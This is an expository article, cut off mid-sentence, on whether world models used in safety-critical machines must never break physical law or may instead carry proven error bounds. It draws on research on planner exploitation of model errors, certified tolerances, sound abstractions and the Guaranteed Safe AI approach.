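# Must World Models in Safety-Critical Systems Always Obey Physical Laws?

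## World models, physical constraints and two kinds of guarantee

A world model predicts the next states or observations of an environment from its current state and an action. Robots, driverless cars and industrial controllers can use one to predict the result of an action before taking it. Most current world models are neural networks fitted to recordings, and fitting alone does not force their predictions to obey the laws of physics. A model may predict that a cup will sink through a table, or that a car will stop in a shorter distance than its tyres allow. Such errors do little harm in a video game, but engineers and researchers disagree about whether a model that can make them should be used at all in a machine that can kill someone.

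The term "world model" is old and loosely defined. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such models, traces the term to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small models of reality. World Labs also complains that the term now covers both a video model that draws attractive but impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully.

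A formal definition helps. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, write a world model as a map

$$T\colon \mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\to\Pi(\mathcal{S}),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\Pi(\mathcal{S})$ the set of probability distributions over states. The output is a distribution because the same action in the same apparent situation can turn out in several ways. A model that always gives a single answer is the special case where all the probability falls on one state.

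In practice, a machine never sees the full state, only camera images and sensor readings, so the model first has to build an internal state from the history of observations and actions, and then predict from that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can look equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that determines whether an action is safe.

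To predict more than one step ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input and repeats the process. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model predicts. An error at the first step of a rollout becomes part of the input to the second, so small errors can grow.

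### Three learned kinds and the physics engine

Latent-dynamics models compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learn how that list changes under an action. DreamerV3, a widely used example, splits the latent state into a deterministic part that carries memory and a random part that represents uncertainty. It uses both parts to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the observation. Its controller learns entirely from rollouts in this compressed space, as described in *DiffDreamer* (2026), which couples the design to a simulator for fast quadrotor flight. Compression reduces computation, but *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes models of this family as discarding any structure that good decisions on the training task do not need. For example, the mass of a load may have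 no identifiable place in the latent state.

Video-generating models predict pixels. Some produce each frame by starting from noise and removing it in stages (diffusion), while others predict one piece of the image after another. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), which announced Google DeepMind's newest such model on 27 October, lists "advanced physics" among the model's features. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page also lists limits: visual details and object permanence can drift as a simulation runs, a session lasts about a minute, and complex interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem. An advantage of these models is that people can inspect their output directly. But the pixels are not labelled with mass or force, and a scene can look right even when the motion in it is impossible.

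Joint-embedding models (JEPAs, for joint-embedding predictive architectures) also predict in an abstract space, but their training doesn't involve reconstructing pixels or, usually, predicting reward. The model learns to encode observations and to predict the encoding of what comes next. This makes planning faster. V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans movements for robot arms, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels, according to Wang, Deng and colleagues. Progress in 2026 has been quick. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a rise in planning success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports that stacking three predictors, each looking further ahead in coarser terms, raised a simulated four-legged robot's success in a maze from 18% to 73%. The upper levels kept the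 robot's position but lost much of the detail of its legs. That is sensible for navigating a maze, but it leaves little information at those levels for checking whether a knee joint stays within its limits.

Physics engines such as MuJoCo and Isaac Sim instead start from written equations of motion. At each small time step, the engine finds which bodies touch, computes the contact and friction forces, and updates the motion of every body. Wang, Deng and colleagues credit such engines with formal guarantees that learned models lack: conservation of energy and momentum, solid bodies that do not pass through one another, and contact forces that stay within the limits of friction. These guarantees hold only to the accuracy of the solver. A finite time step lets energy drift slightly, and MuJoCo's contact model allows a little overlap by design. The engine also covers only phenomena whose equations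 someone has written down, and whoever sets it up must supply the masses and friction coefficients.

So the kinds differ in whether anyone can read off the quantities in a physical law. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that, of the 163 papers in their survey that present a working system, only 6 describe one that lets a user query objects' states or physical parameters while the model runs.

### What the model is for

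The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the prediction is used. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three uses, which correspond roughly to choosing actions in a running system, testing a system before release, and generating the experience a system learns from.

A planner proposes many action sequences, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and takes the one that scores best. This search makes the model's errors worse because it favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for one candidate action in a thousand, and the planner compares a thousand candidates. If the errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one such action, which then has a good chance of being chosen because it looks better than it is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot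 approaching a half-hidden obstacle. The obstacle drops out of the model's internal state, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

A world model used for testing before release runs outside the machine being tested. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, to generate matching camera and lidar data for events its cars hardly ever meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A simulated crash hurts nobody, but the simulation can give false confidence. If simulated cars brake better than real ones, a bad driving policy passes the test. Waymo simulates these events because, it says, they are almost impossible to capture at scale in reality. For the same reason, few recordings exist to check the simulation against.

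The third use is training data. The world model may be gone by the time the machine is deployed, but its errors can persist in the policy trained on that data. A robot hand trained in a simulated world where nothing slips may grip real objects too loosely, and if this caused an accident, the machine would no longer contain a world model to inspect. One model can also serve several purposes. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, uses its X-World for closed-loop testing, reinforcement learning and producing data on rare situations, as Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026) reported in December.

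A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) covers a related class, "mission-critical" systems, in which a wrong control action has severe, immediate and physical consequences, such as overheating a data centre or destabilising a power grid. Both labels apply to a system in a particular role, never to a model alone. Genie 4 is not safety-critical when it generates a film scene, but a video model has a safety-critical role if its output determines whether a car goes on sale, even though the model doesn't run in the car.

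### Physical constraints

A physical constraint is a condition that every real trajectory meets. It can be written as an equation or inequality relating a state, an action and the next state. There are three kinds of constraint, some firmer than others.

Conservation laws are equations, so checking one requires counting every term. When someone pours water from a jug into a glass, the water the jug loses equals the water the glass gains plus any that spills. A braking car's kinetic energy becomes heat in the brakes and tyres, so a model that tracks only the car's speed lacks the information needed to check that energy balances. Its predictions can be checked only for whether the car speeds up on a level road with the engine off.

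Inequalities describe what cannot happen. A mug can rest on a table or be held above it, but the two cannot overlap. Friction is limited by $|F_t|\le\mu F_n$, which means the sideways force at a contact cannot exceed the pressing force times a coefficient $\mu$. This is why a book on a tilting board stays put up to some angle and then slides. Actuators also have limits. A cordless drill has a maximum torque, and a prediction in which it exceeds that torque is wrong.

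Material laws describe how particular materials behave, and they contain numbers that someone has to measure. The spring in a kitchen scale compresses in proportion to the weight on it, $F=kx$, where $k$ is that spring's stiffness. A model with the wrong $k$ still obeys a spring law, but for a different spring, and no spring follows the law once the load permanently deforms it. The friction limit is a hybrid, an inequality with a measured number in it. Ghosh's requirement that a model be "physically grounded" covers both conservation and material behaviour, so meeting it takes good measurements as well as correct equations.

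Developers can make a constraint soft or hard. A soft constraint is a penalty in training, which then minimises prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the size of the violation, where $\lambda$ sets how much violations count. This makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. A hard constraint is built into the model or imposed on its output, so that every output meets it to numerical tolerance. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Wang, Deng and colleagues classify PIN-WM, a robotics model that learns mass and friction from images, under "hard physics" because it contains equations of motion, but they say those equations enter as a penalty, which is a soft constraint by the definitions here.

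### "Always" and "usually"

Jie Zou of the University of York describes safety assurance as building justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely "within its intended context" (Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*). Guarantees about models also depend on the intended context. Let $C$ be the guaranteed property. It might be a physical constraint or, in a different kind of guarantee, a limit on how far the prediction is from the truth.

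"Always" means that for every input $(s,a)$ in a stated domain $D$, every output the model can give satisfies $C$. "Usually" means that when inputs come from a stated distribution $Q$,

$$\Pr_{(s,a)\sim Q}\big[\text{the output satisfies } C\big]\ \ge\ 1-p.$$

A forklift's model could be guaranteed always to keep predicted loads from passing through shelves, for loads up to 1,000 kg and speeds up to 3 metres per second. The guarantee does not cover a 1,200 kg load. Shrinking the domain $D$ makes such a guarantee easier to prove, but a small enough domain makes it useless.

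The meaning of "usually" depends just as much on $Q$. Suppose 1% of the test drives are on ice, and the model is wrong on every icy drive and right on all others. It satisfies the guarantee with $p=0.01$, even though its error rate on an icy morning is 100%. The unit in which errors are counted also matters. With an error probability of one in a thousand per prediction, a controller that makes ten predictions a second would meet 36 errors an hour on average.

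An "always" guarantee on $D$ becomes a "usually" guarantee in use unless inputs are certain to stay inside $D$. If real inputs fall outside $D$ with probability $\varepsilon$, a model that always satisfies $C$ on $D$ violates it in use with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This is one reason for Ghosh's test for admission to a control loop, which requires a model either to predict the consequence of an action within a certified tolerance or to report that it cannot.

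The difference between the two guarantees matters when something, such as a planner, chooses the inputs. A planner searching for good outcomes does not draw its actions from $Q$, so a low error rate measured on $Q$ may not hold for the actions it picks. A guarantee over all of $D$ still holds as long as the search stays inside $D$. Both guarantees can fail in rollouts, because after the first step the inputs are the model's own predictions, which may lie outside $D$ or differ from anything drawn from $Q$.

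Four views of what a safety-critical system needs follow from these choices:

- A world model that can break physical law at all, however seldom, should not be in the system.
- What the system needs is a proven bound on the model's error, and a prediction may break a law slightly so long as it stays within the bound.
- An approximate model is good enough once testing has shown its errors to be sufficiently rare and small for the use in question.
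- The guarantee should sit outside the model, as Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, propose, with a separate safety filter that uses the model's predictions but accepts, modifies or rejects each action under its own assumptions.

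## The case that a model must never break physical law

*Worlds Over Words*, a May 2026 Silicon Sands News essay for investors and executives, argues that where a wrong prediction can kill, "a model that typically obeys the laws of physics is not sufficient", and that the model must obey them every time. The claim concerns video-generating models and builds on computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that a model that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail, either by blurring many possible futures together or by inventing a specific wrong one.

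Silicon Sands News' *Responsible AI* page credits the newsletter's articles to Seth Dobrin, who is also chief executive of ARYA Labs. The company offers commercial licences for a world model built on written physical laws, according to its press release *An A.I. Architecture Worth Billions Has a Mathematical Ceiling, New Proofs Show* (2026). Dobrin therefore gains if customers adopt the standard he proposes in the essay. His arguments still have to be judged on their merits, and academic researchers have also made several of them.

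At its strongest, the view rests on four arguments:

1. Nobody can undo some of the actions that a safety-critical system takes. One impossible prediction can lead to such an action, and no number of correct predictions makes up for it. So the acceptable number of impossible predictions is zero.
2. A machine makes an enormous number of predictions over its working life. If each has even a tiny chance of breaking a physical law, violations are practically certain. So only a rate of exactly zero is low enough.
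3. A planner's search favours actions that the model is too optimistic about. So it will find the violations a model allows, however rare they are in ordinary use.
4. A system can throw out a bad prediction only if something recognises it as bad. An impossible rollout can look as realistic and as confident as a sound one. So developers have to exclude violations in advance.

### One irreversible mistake

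Ghosh gives the most careful version of the argument from irreversible harm. A slightly worse prediction in a game loses a few points, but a single action that breaches a physical limit in a power grid may be unrecoverable. The important quantity is therefore the probability of ever crossing the limit, which average error does little to measure. Ghosh thinks this explains why operators with plenty of data still run their plants on crude rules of thumb, because those rules have a known worst case even though they waste energy.

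Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish two kinds of error in generated predictions. Perceptual hallucinations, such as a blurred texture, affect only how the prediction looks. Dynamical hallucinations look realistic but break a law, as when a glass shatters before anything hits it or a tumour shrinks without treatment. They regard dynamical hallucinations as unacceptable in medical settings where a doctor can neither experiment on the patient nor reverse a mistake.

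The tumour example fits poorly with a rule that has no exceptions. Doctors have documented rare cases of tumours shrinking without treatment, and a model that ruled this out would be wrong about those patients. Many "laws" in medicine are strong regularities, and enforcing them as strictly as conservation of energy would cause errors. Chen and Zhu's own remedies also don't require that a model never break a physical law. The two count as grounded some models that only learn physical regularities from video, and nothing stops these models from breaking one.

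A bigger gap in the argument is that the errors used to support it need not break any physical law. *Worlds Over Words* cites a car that mispredicts a pedestrian's path, a drug factory that mispredicts the effect of a process fault, and a weapon that misidentifies its target. In the first example, the pedestrian may step off the kerb or stay on it, and both are physically possible. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in machines, describes a similar real case. A driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street because its perception software misread the situation and its planner pulled over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over was physically possible, though the harm it caused was irreversible.

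Irreversibility alone doesn't justify requiring zero violations either. If death were so bad that any non-zero risk of it was unacceptable, nobody could run any dangerous machine, since brakes and sensors fail too. Irreversibility does mean that the tolerable rate has to be very low. Whether a learned model can get low enough depends on how many chances it has to go wrong.

### Small rates, many predictions

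Suppose a model breaks a physical law once in a million predictions and a machine makes ten predictions a second. The average time between violations is

$$\frac{1}{10\times 10^{-6}}=100{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 28 hours. If violations are independent, the machine has a 25% chance of meeting at least one in an eight-hour shift. A fleet of 1,000 machines meets 36 an hour, which comes to about 315,000 a year if they run continuously. To get the fleet down to one violation a year, the rate would have to fall to about three in a trillion.

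Ten predictions a second is low for a planner, because planners also predict the results of actions they never take. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a standard planner that tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, with five predicted steps per sequence. Each plan therefore requires 45,000 predictions. At one violation per million predictions, the search would include at least one violation for about 4% of plans.

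The obvious reply is that many violations are harmless, such as a predicted cup that overlaps a table by a hundredth of a millimetre. A violation hurts someone only if it changes the machine's action, the new action is dangerous, and nothing corrects it afterwards. If each of these happened one time in a hundred, the fleet's 36 violations an hour would cause about one harm every three years.

Those fractions are only illustrative, but the structure is right. Wang and colleagues trace errors through six stages, from data and internal state through prediction and planning to action and feedback, and conclude that nobody can infer a system's safety from its predictive accuracy alone. Later stages can also repair a mistake. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, a robot arm moving a cube succeeded 64% of the time when it carried out a single plan and 70% when it could stop and replan.

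Someone who holds the strict view can reasonably reply that multiplying the fractions assumes they are independent, but one unusual situation can affect all of them. Fog might cause the impossible prediction, make the chosen action more dangerous, and blind the backup sensor. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of common-mode failure in systems where the predictor and evaluator share data and internal representations. A planner's search also raises the first fraction.

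### What a search finds

Tian and colleagues measured how much a search exploits a model's errors. Their planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores (roughly, those predicted to end nearest the goal), draws the next 300 from around those, and repeats. They tested it on 148 versions of one task, in which an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, and ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

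Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through round 30, so the plans scored better even as their success rate dropped after round 11. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

With longer searches, seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved. The other six failed on at most 8%, and two of those failed on none. These are small simulated tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to a car or a surgical robot, but they show that a planner can turn a good plan into a bad one simply by searching longer. *SAFER* (2026), which deals with planning for driverless cars, also describes planners being drawn towards errors in situations that the training data did not cover. It adds that the usual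 remedies, which keep the planner close to familiar situations, rule out any better actions further away.

There is also a mathematical result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its expected total reward according to the model $T'$. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

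$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that optimising in the model favours the policy that is worse in reality. The paper proves that if the planner can vary its policy continuously, then a model either ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gets at least one pair backwards. (The proof sets aside the degenerate case where all policies are equally good.) A model cannot be merely vague, treating some policies as equal but never reversing any.

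Some reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look before large ones become possible. Let $\delta$ be the greatest distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones, over every state and action, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot prefer different policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

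$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the safe horizon is about 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second. With $\delta$ at one in a thousand, it is about 33 steps, or three seconds. Because $\delta$ is the worst-case error, a low average error in testing does not show that $\delta$ is low. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Even according to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

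This is good evidence that planners make inaccurate models more dangerous, but weaker evidence for a rule about physical law, because a planner can exploit any favourable error, including a physically possible one. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the door task to faulty training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model learned to underestimate movement by half. Like a wrong spring stiffness, this error is physically possible. Retraining on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%.

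The theorem also does not distinguish between kinds of error. A physics engine that uses a friction coefficient of 0.5 for a floor where the true value is 0.4 breaks no physical law, but a planner that relies on it will brake too late.

### Confident mistakes

Tian and colleagues tested whether a system could spot bad predictions in order to ignore them. They scored how well different measures separated plans that would fail from plans that would work, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on the door task and 0.55 on the cube task. Distance from the training data, a common test for unfamiliar situations, scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other detectors reached 0.63. For all but one of the failing plans on the door task, the predicted final scene was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

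So the premise holds for checks based only on the prediction, at least on these tasks. The planner selected those predictions because they looked successful, so this isn't surprising.

Other researchers are more hopeful about detection. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) separates three failures that may need different tests. The model may misread the starting scene, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. It may ignore the action, which developers can test for by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error changes. Or it may drift into impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong that teleports back into play after a point. Only the last failure has to break a physical law, since a maze with the wrong walls is still physically possible.

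*MEND* (2026) calls a prediction hallucinated if the real environment could not have produced it from the current state and action. This includes states that are reachable, but not by the action the machine took. Its detector gives each piece of a prediction a suspicion score. In one-step predictions, the fifth of pieces with the highest scores contained about a third of the total error. A random fifth would contain about a fifth, so the detector helps, but about two-thirds of the error lay in pieces with lower scores.

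Checking the prediction against something outside the model seems to help more. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total action between two successive predicted states. Their planner then penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. Success on the door task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. A written physical law can also serve as an outside check, and ARYA Labs builds its system on such laws.

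### ARYA's written checks

*ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a system of many small models, each of which covers a narrow piece of physics, such as how far a beam bends or how heat flows through a solid. Some are solvers, which compute an answer directly from a written equation, and others are learned. *Worlds Over Words* describes the system as having no neural-network parameters, but *ARYA* allows neural networks for complex patterns and where speed matters. Chmiel is chief technology officer of the company that sells the system, so the paper is a seller's account of its own product. It shows what the company thinks a safe system needs, but it cannot settle how well the product works.

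Validation functions check every output before anyone uses it. Each one encodes a law, such as conservation of mass in a chemical reactor, and rejects outputs that break it. The system also compares each learned model's prediction with the relevant solver's result. If the prediction falls outside the solver's tolerance, the system uses the solver's result instead. The company's design for weapons guidance is stricter, since only solvers take part in control, while three learned models advise the human operator.

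This does make something certain. Let $g_i$ measure how far an output breaks the $i$-th encoded law, and let $\tau_i$ be the tolerance for that law. If the software computes every $g_i$ correctly, and every output goes through the check before the machine acts on it, then

$$g_i(\text{output})\le\tau_i\quad\text{for every encoded law } i.$$

The reasoning doesn't depend on training data or test results, so it covers inputs nobody has tried and actions a planner chose because they looked good. For the encoded laws, it resolves the worries about accumulating violations and confident mistakes.

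But an output can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose the system predicts how far a beam will bend from the standard equation, in which deflection is inversely proportional to the stiffness of the material. If someone has entered the stiffness of steel, about 200 gigapascals, but the part is aluminium, at about 70, the beam will bend almost three times as far as predicted, even though the prediction satisfies the equation exactly. The equation itself assumes a slender beam and a small deflection. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge such limits when they claim certainty for each solver only "within its domain of applicability". The checks also need outputs that contain the quantities in the laws, and the pixels of a generated video don't contain them.

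*Worlds Over Words* blurs this difference when it compares two answers about a factory. A generative model might give a 73% probability that a process will produce a defective batch, whereas ARYA's system proves whether the process will violate specified physical constraints. These are answers to different questions, because a batch can meet every constraint and still be defective if a supplier sent contaminated material. A probability estimated from past batches might reflect that risk.

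ARYA Labs' other claims are also narrower than "always". It promises bounded error over very long rollouts only for "non-chaotic systems with known laws". Turbulent air is chaotic, meaning tiny errors in the starting state grow quickly, and no known law predicts what a pedestrian will do next. In the same press release, Chmiel recommends the product for its "error bounds you can write down". Bounding a model's error is different from guaranteeing that it never breaks a physical law, and is more useful for many purposes.

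### What Ghosh's definition requires

Ghosh's July 2026 paper shares much of Dobrin's outlook but ends up with a different requirement. A mission-critical world model, on Ghosh's definition, must have four properties at once:

- It is physically grounded, so its predictions respect conservation laws and the behaviour of the materials involved.
- It is verifiable, so it can bound, certify or at least flag the validity of a prediction before a controller uses it.
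- It runs in real time. That means milliseconds to seconds for power electronics, and up to minutes for the temperature of a whole building.
- It is causal and controllable, so it predicts what an intervention will do, with the right direction, size and timing.

A model that learns only from recorded data can easily miss the last property. In a data centre whose controller turns up the cooling whenever the servers run hot, strong cooling and high temperatures occur together. A model fitted to that data might predict that more cooling makes the room hotter.

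Ghosh's requirement of physical grounding is close to Dobrin's position. He says a model fails it if anyone can get the model to produce a rollout that violates the balance of energy or mass, however realistic the rollout looks. But he also accepts training penalties as one way to achieve grounding, and a penalty only makes violations rarer, so his definition is not quite consistent on whether a rare violation disqualifies a model. Elsewhere he says that building physics into a model is far more trustworthy than encouraging it through training.

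Ghosh's acceptance test is clearer. For every proposed action, a model must return either a certified tolerance or a refusal. A model is disqualified if it makes a confident prediction outside the region where it is valid, which he calls silent failure. He doesn't accept disagreement among several copies of a network as a certificate, because it tends to rise with error but guarantees nothing. He cites a data-centre cooling controller from the early 2010s as proof that a system can pass.

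A model can meet this requirement without exact physics. Suppose servers must stay below 30°C, and a model predicts 27°C with a certified tolerance of half a degree. Even if the model's calculation leaves out a little heat, the operator can act on the prediction because the true temperature cannot exceed 27.5°C. If the model has no valid tolerance for an unusual setting, it can return no prediction, and the operator can use the old rule of thumb.

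However, the safety of a refusal depends on the fallback. A data centre can run its cooling at full power for an hour, but a car on a motorway has no equally simple default. A model could also pass the test by refusing every time, so Ghosh wants refusals to be informative.

A certified tolerance also addresses most of Dobrin's concerns. If its assumptions hold, it applies to every prediction, so errors beyond the tolerance do not build up across a fleet. It covers the actions a planner seeks out, provided they stay inside the certified region. It also limits the damage from a wrong prediction, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the safety margin.

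A warehouse robot's stopping distance could be predicted with either of two models. The first conserves energy exactly but treats a wet floor as dry, so it predicts a stop in two metres when the robot needs four. The second fails to account for 1% of the energy, but its error is proven to be at most ten centimetres on dry floors, and it gives no prediction for wet ones. A rule against breaking physical law would allow the first model and ban the second. Ghosh's acceptance test does the opposite, and there is reason to prefer it, because a robot relying on the first model could hit a person standing three metres ahead on a wet floor.

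## The case for proven error bounds instead of exact physics

If a model predicts a robot's stopping distance to within ten centimetres, the robot can stay safe by braking ten centimetres early. People who favour error bounds reason from cases like this that an inexact model is acceptable, even if it slightly breaks a physical law, as long as someone has proven how large its error can be and the planner leaves room for it.

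One way to make this precise is to have the model return a set of possible next states instead of a single one. Let $F(s,a)$ be the set it returns for state $s$ and action $a$. The model is a sound abstraction on a domain $D$ if, for every state $s$ in $D$ and every available action $a$,

$$s'\in F(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the real next state. If chance could lead to several next states, the set must contain all of them. A single prediction with a proven error bound $\varepsilon$ is a simple case, in which the set contains every state within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction.

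A planner can then reject any action for which $F(s,a)$ contains an unsafe state. To look further ahead, it applies $F$ to every state in the current set:

$$S_{t+1}=\bigcup_{s\in S_t}F(s,a_t).$$

If $S_0$ contains the real starting state, then $S_1$ contains the real state after one step, $S_2$ contains it after two, and so on for as long as the sets stay inside $D$. An ordinary rollout can drift away from reality without any sign, but here the sets grow as the uncertainty grows.

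Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a more general definition, which lets the model leave details out. Let $f$ be the real dynamics, $\alpha$ the relation that turns a real state into its simplified descriptions, and $g$ the simplified dynamics. Reading each side from left to right, they require

$$f\circ \alpha\ \preceq\ \alpha\circ g.$$

Given a simplified description of the world's current state, the model must predict a set of outcomes that includes every outcome the real world could produce, simplified in the same way. A model of a braking car may therefore ignore tyre temperature and road texture, as long as its predictions allow for every effect those factors could have.

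### Braking without knowing the friction

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. If it brakes as hard as friction allows, Newton's laws give a stopping distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The car has no way to measure $\mu$, but its designers know that it lies between 0.3 on a slippery road and 0.8 on a dry one. The stopping distance is then between about 25 and 68 metres.

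A planner that keeps 68 metres clear is safe on all these roads without a friction estimate. If the planner instead assumes $\mu=0.7$, it also obeys Newton's laws exactly but allows only 29 metres. If $\mu$ is really 0.3, the car then hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second, three-quarters of its original speed.

To stay safe, the cautious planner leaves 68 metres even on a dry road, where 25 would be enough. If a sensor could establish that friction was at least 0.5, the planner could cut the gap to 41 metres. Much of the technical work on bounds aims to shrink the set of possible outcomes in this way without excluding the real one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a model that allows every outcome is sound, but such a model is useless for planning.

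A sound set may also contain physically impossible outcomes. After two seconds of braking, the car has covered between 24.3 and 34.1 metres and is moving at between 4.3 and 14.1 metres per second. A program that stores only these two ranges allows for a car that has covered 24.3 metres and is still moving at 14.1 metres per second. This is impossible, because a braking car that ends at 14.1 metres per second was moving at least that fast throughout and must have covered at least 28 metres. A rule against ever predicting the impossible would ban this model, even though the only harm from including the impossible case is that the planner becomes more cautious.

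### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, build a general approach to AI safety on this idea. Their "guaranteed safe" systems have three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. For the car, the specification might be that it never touches the obstacle, and the verifier would prove this for every friction value from 0.3 to 0.8. The AI that proposes the driving plans can remain a black box.

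Advocates of proven bounds think testing alone cannot give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the tests. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Better steel and inspection presumably helped too. But bridge design is a good precedent for bounds in particular, since engineers design for a maximum load without predicting the weight of each lorry.

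Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The braking examples in this table do not come from their paper.

| Level | World model | What it might be for a braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A driving policy trained on recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A video model that generates the road ahead |
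| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A network that proposes how rain and tyre wear affect braking, checked against published models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same proposals after tyre engineers have gone through every link |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A set of stopping distances proven to contain every one that physics allows |
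| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands more than a set brake pressure |

Today's learned simulators, including video-generating models, are at level 1. Writing equations of motion into a model isn't enough for level 4, because a physics engine that runs with a single friction value returns one outcome instead of a set of possible outcomes.

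One system can mix levels, with strong models of the engineered parts and weaker ones of society. To account for people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They call level 4 very ambitious because it would take immense computation, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging to construct.

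In their view, even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the condition of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical law alone. People have to infer it from observation and allow for what they don't know.

The guarantee can also be a probability. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At ten steps a second, guaranteeing a 99.9% chance of staying safe for an hour would require an $\varepsilon$ of about three in a hundred million.

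### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024 to develop this approach. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

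The plan changed in late 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He saw less value in paying a team to train specialised AI for the verification work because he thought general models would soon be able to do much of it. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme shortly before applications closed.

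By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a rewritten plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training AI into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme also stopped relying on international agreement about gatekeepers, which had become less likely to come in time, and turned to making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, partly because software produces results faster than physical systems.

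None of these reasons is a failed attempt to bound a physical system's behaviour. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and robots working near people as possible applications. But the programme is due to end in late 2027 and software comes first, so a demonstration on a physical machine may come late or not at all.

### Error bounds for simplified physics

Engineers were bounding the errors of fast predictive models well before the current interest in world models. A reduced-order model replaces a detailed description of a physical system with a few numbers so that a controller can run the model in real time. Ghosh's main example, the data-centre cooling controller, illustrates this.

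Sensors recorded the air temperature at about 100 points while the cooling and the computing load varied. A method called proper orthogonal decomposition then found a few spatial patterns that accounted for most of the variation. The temperature at place $x$ and time $t$ is approximately

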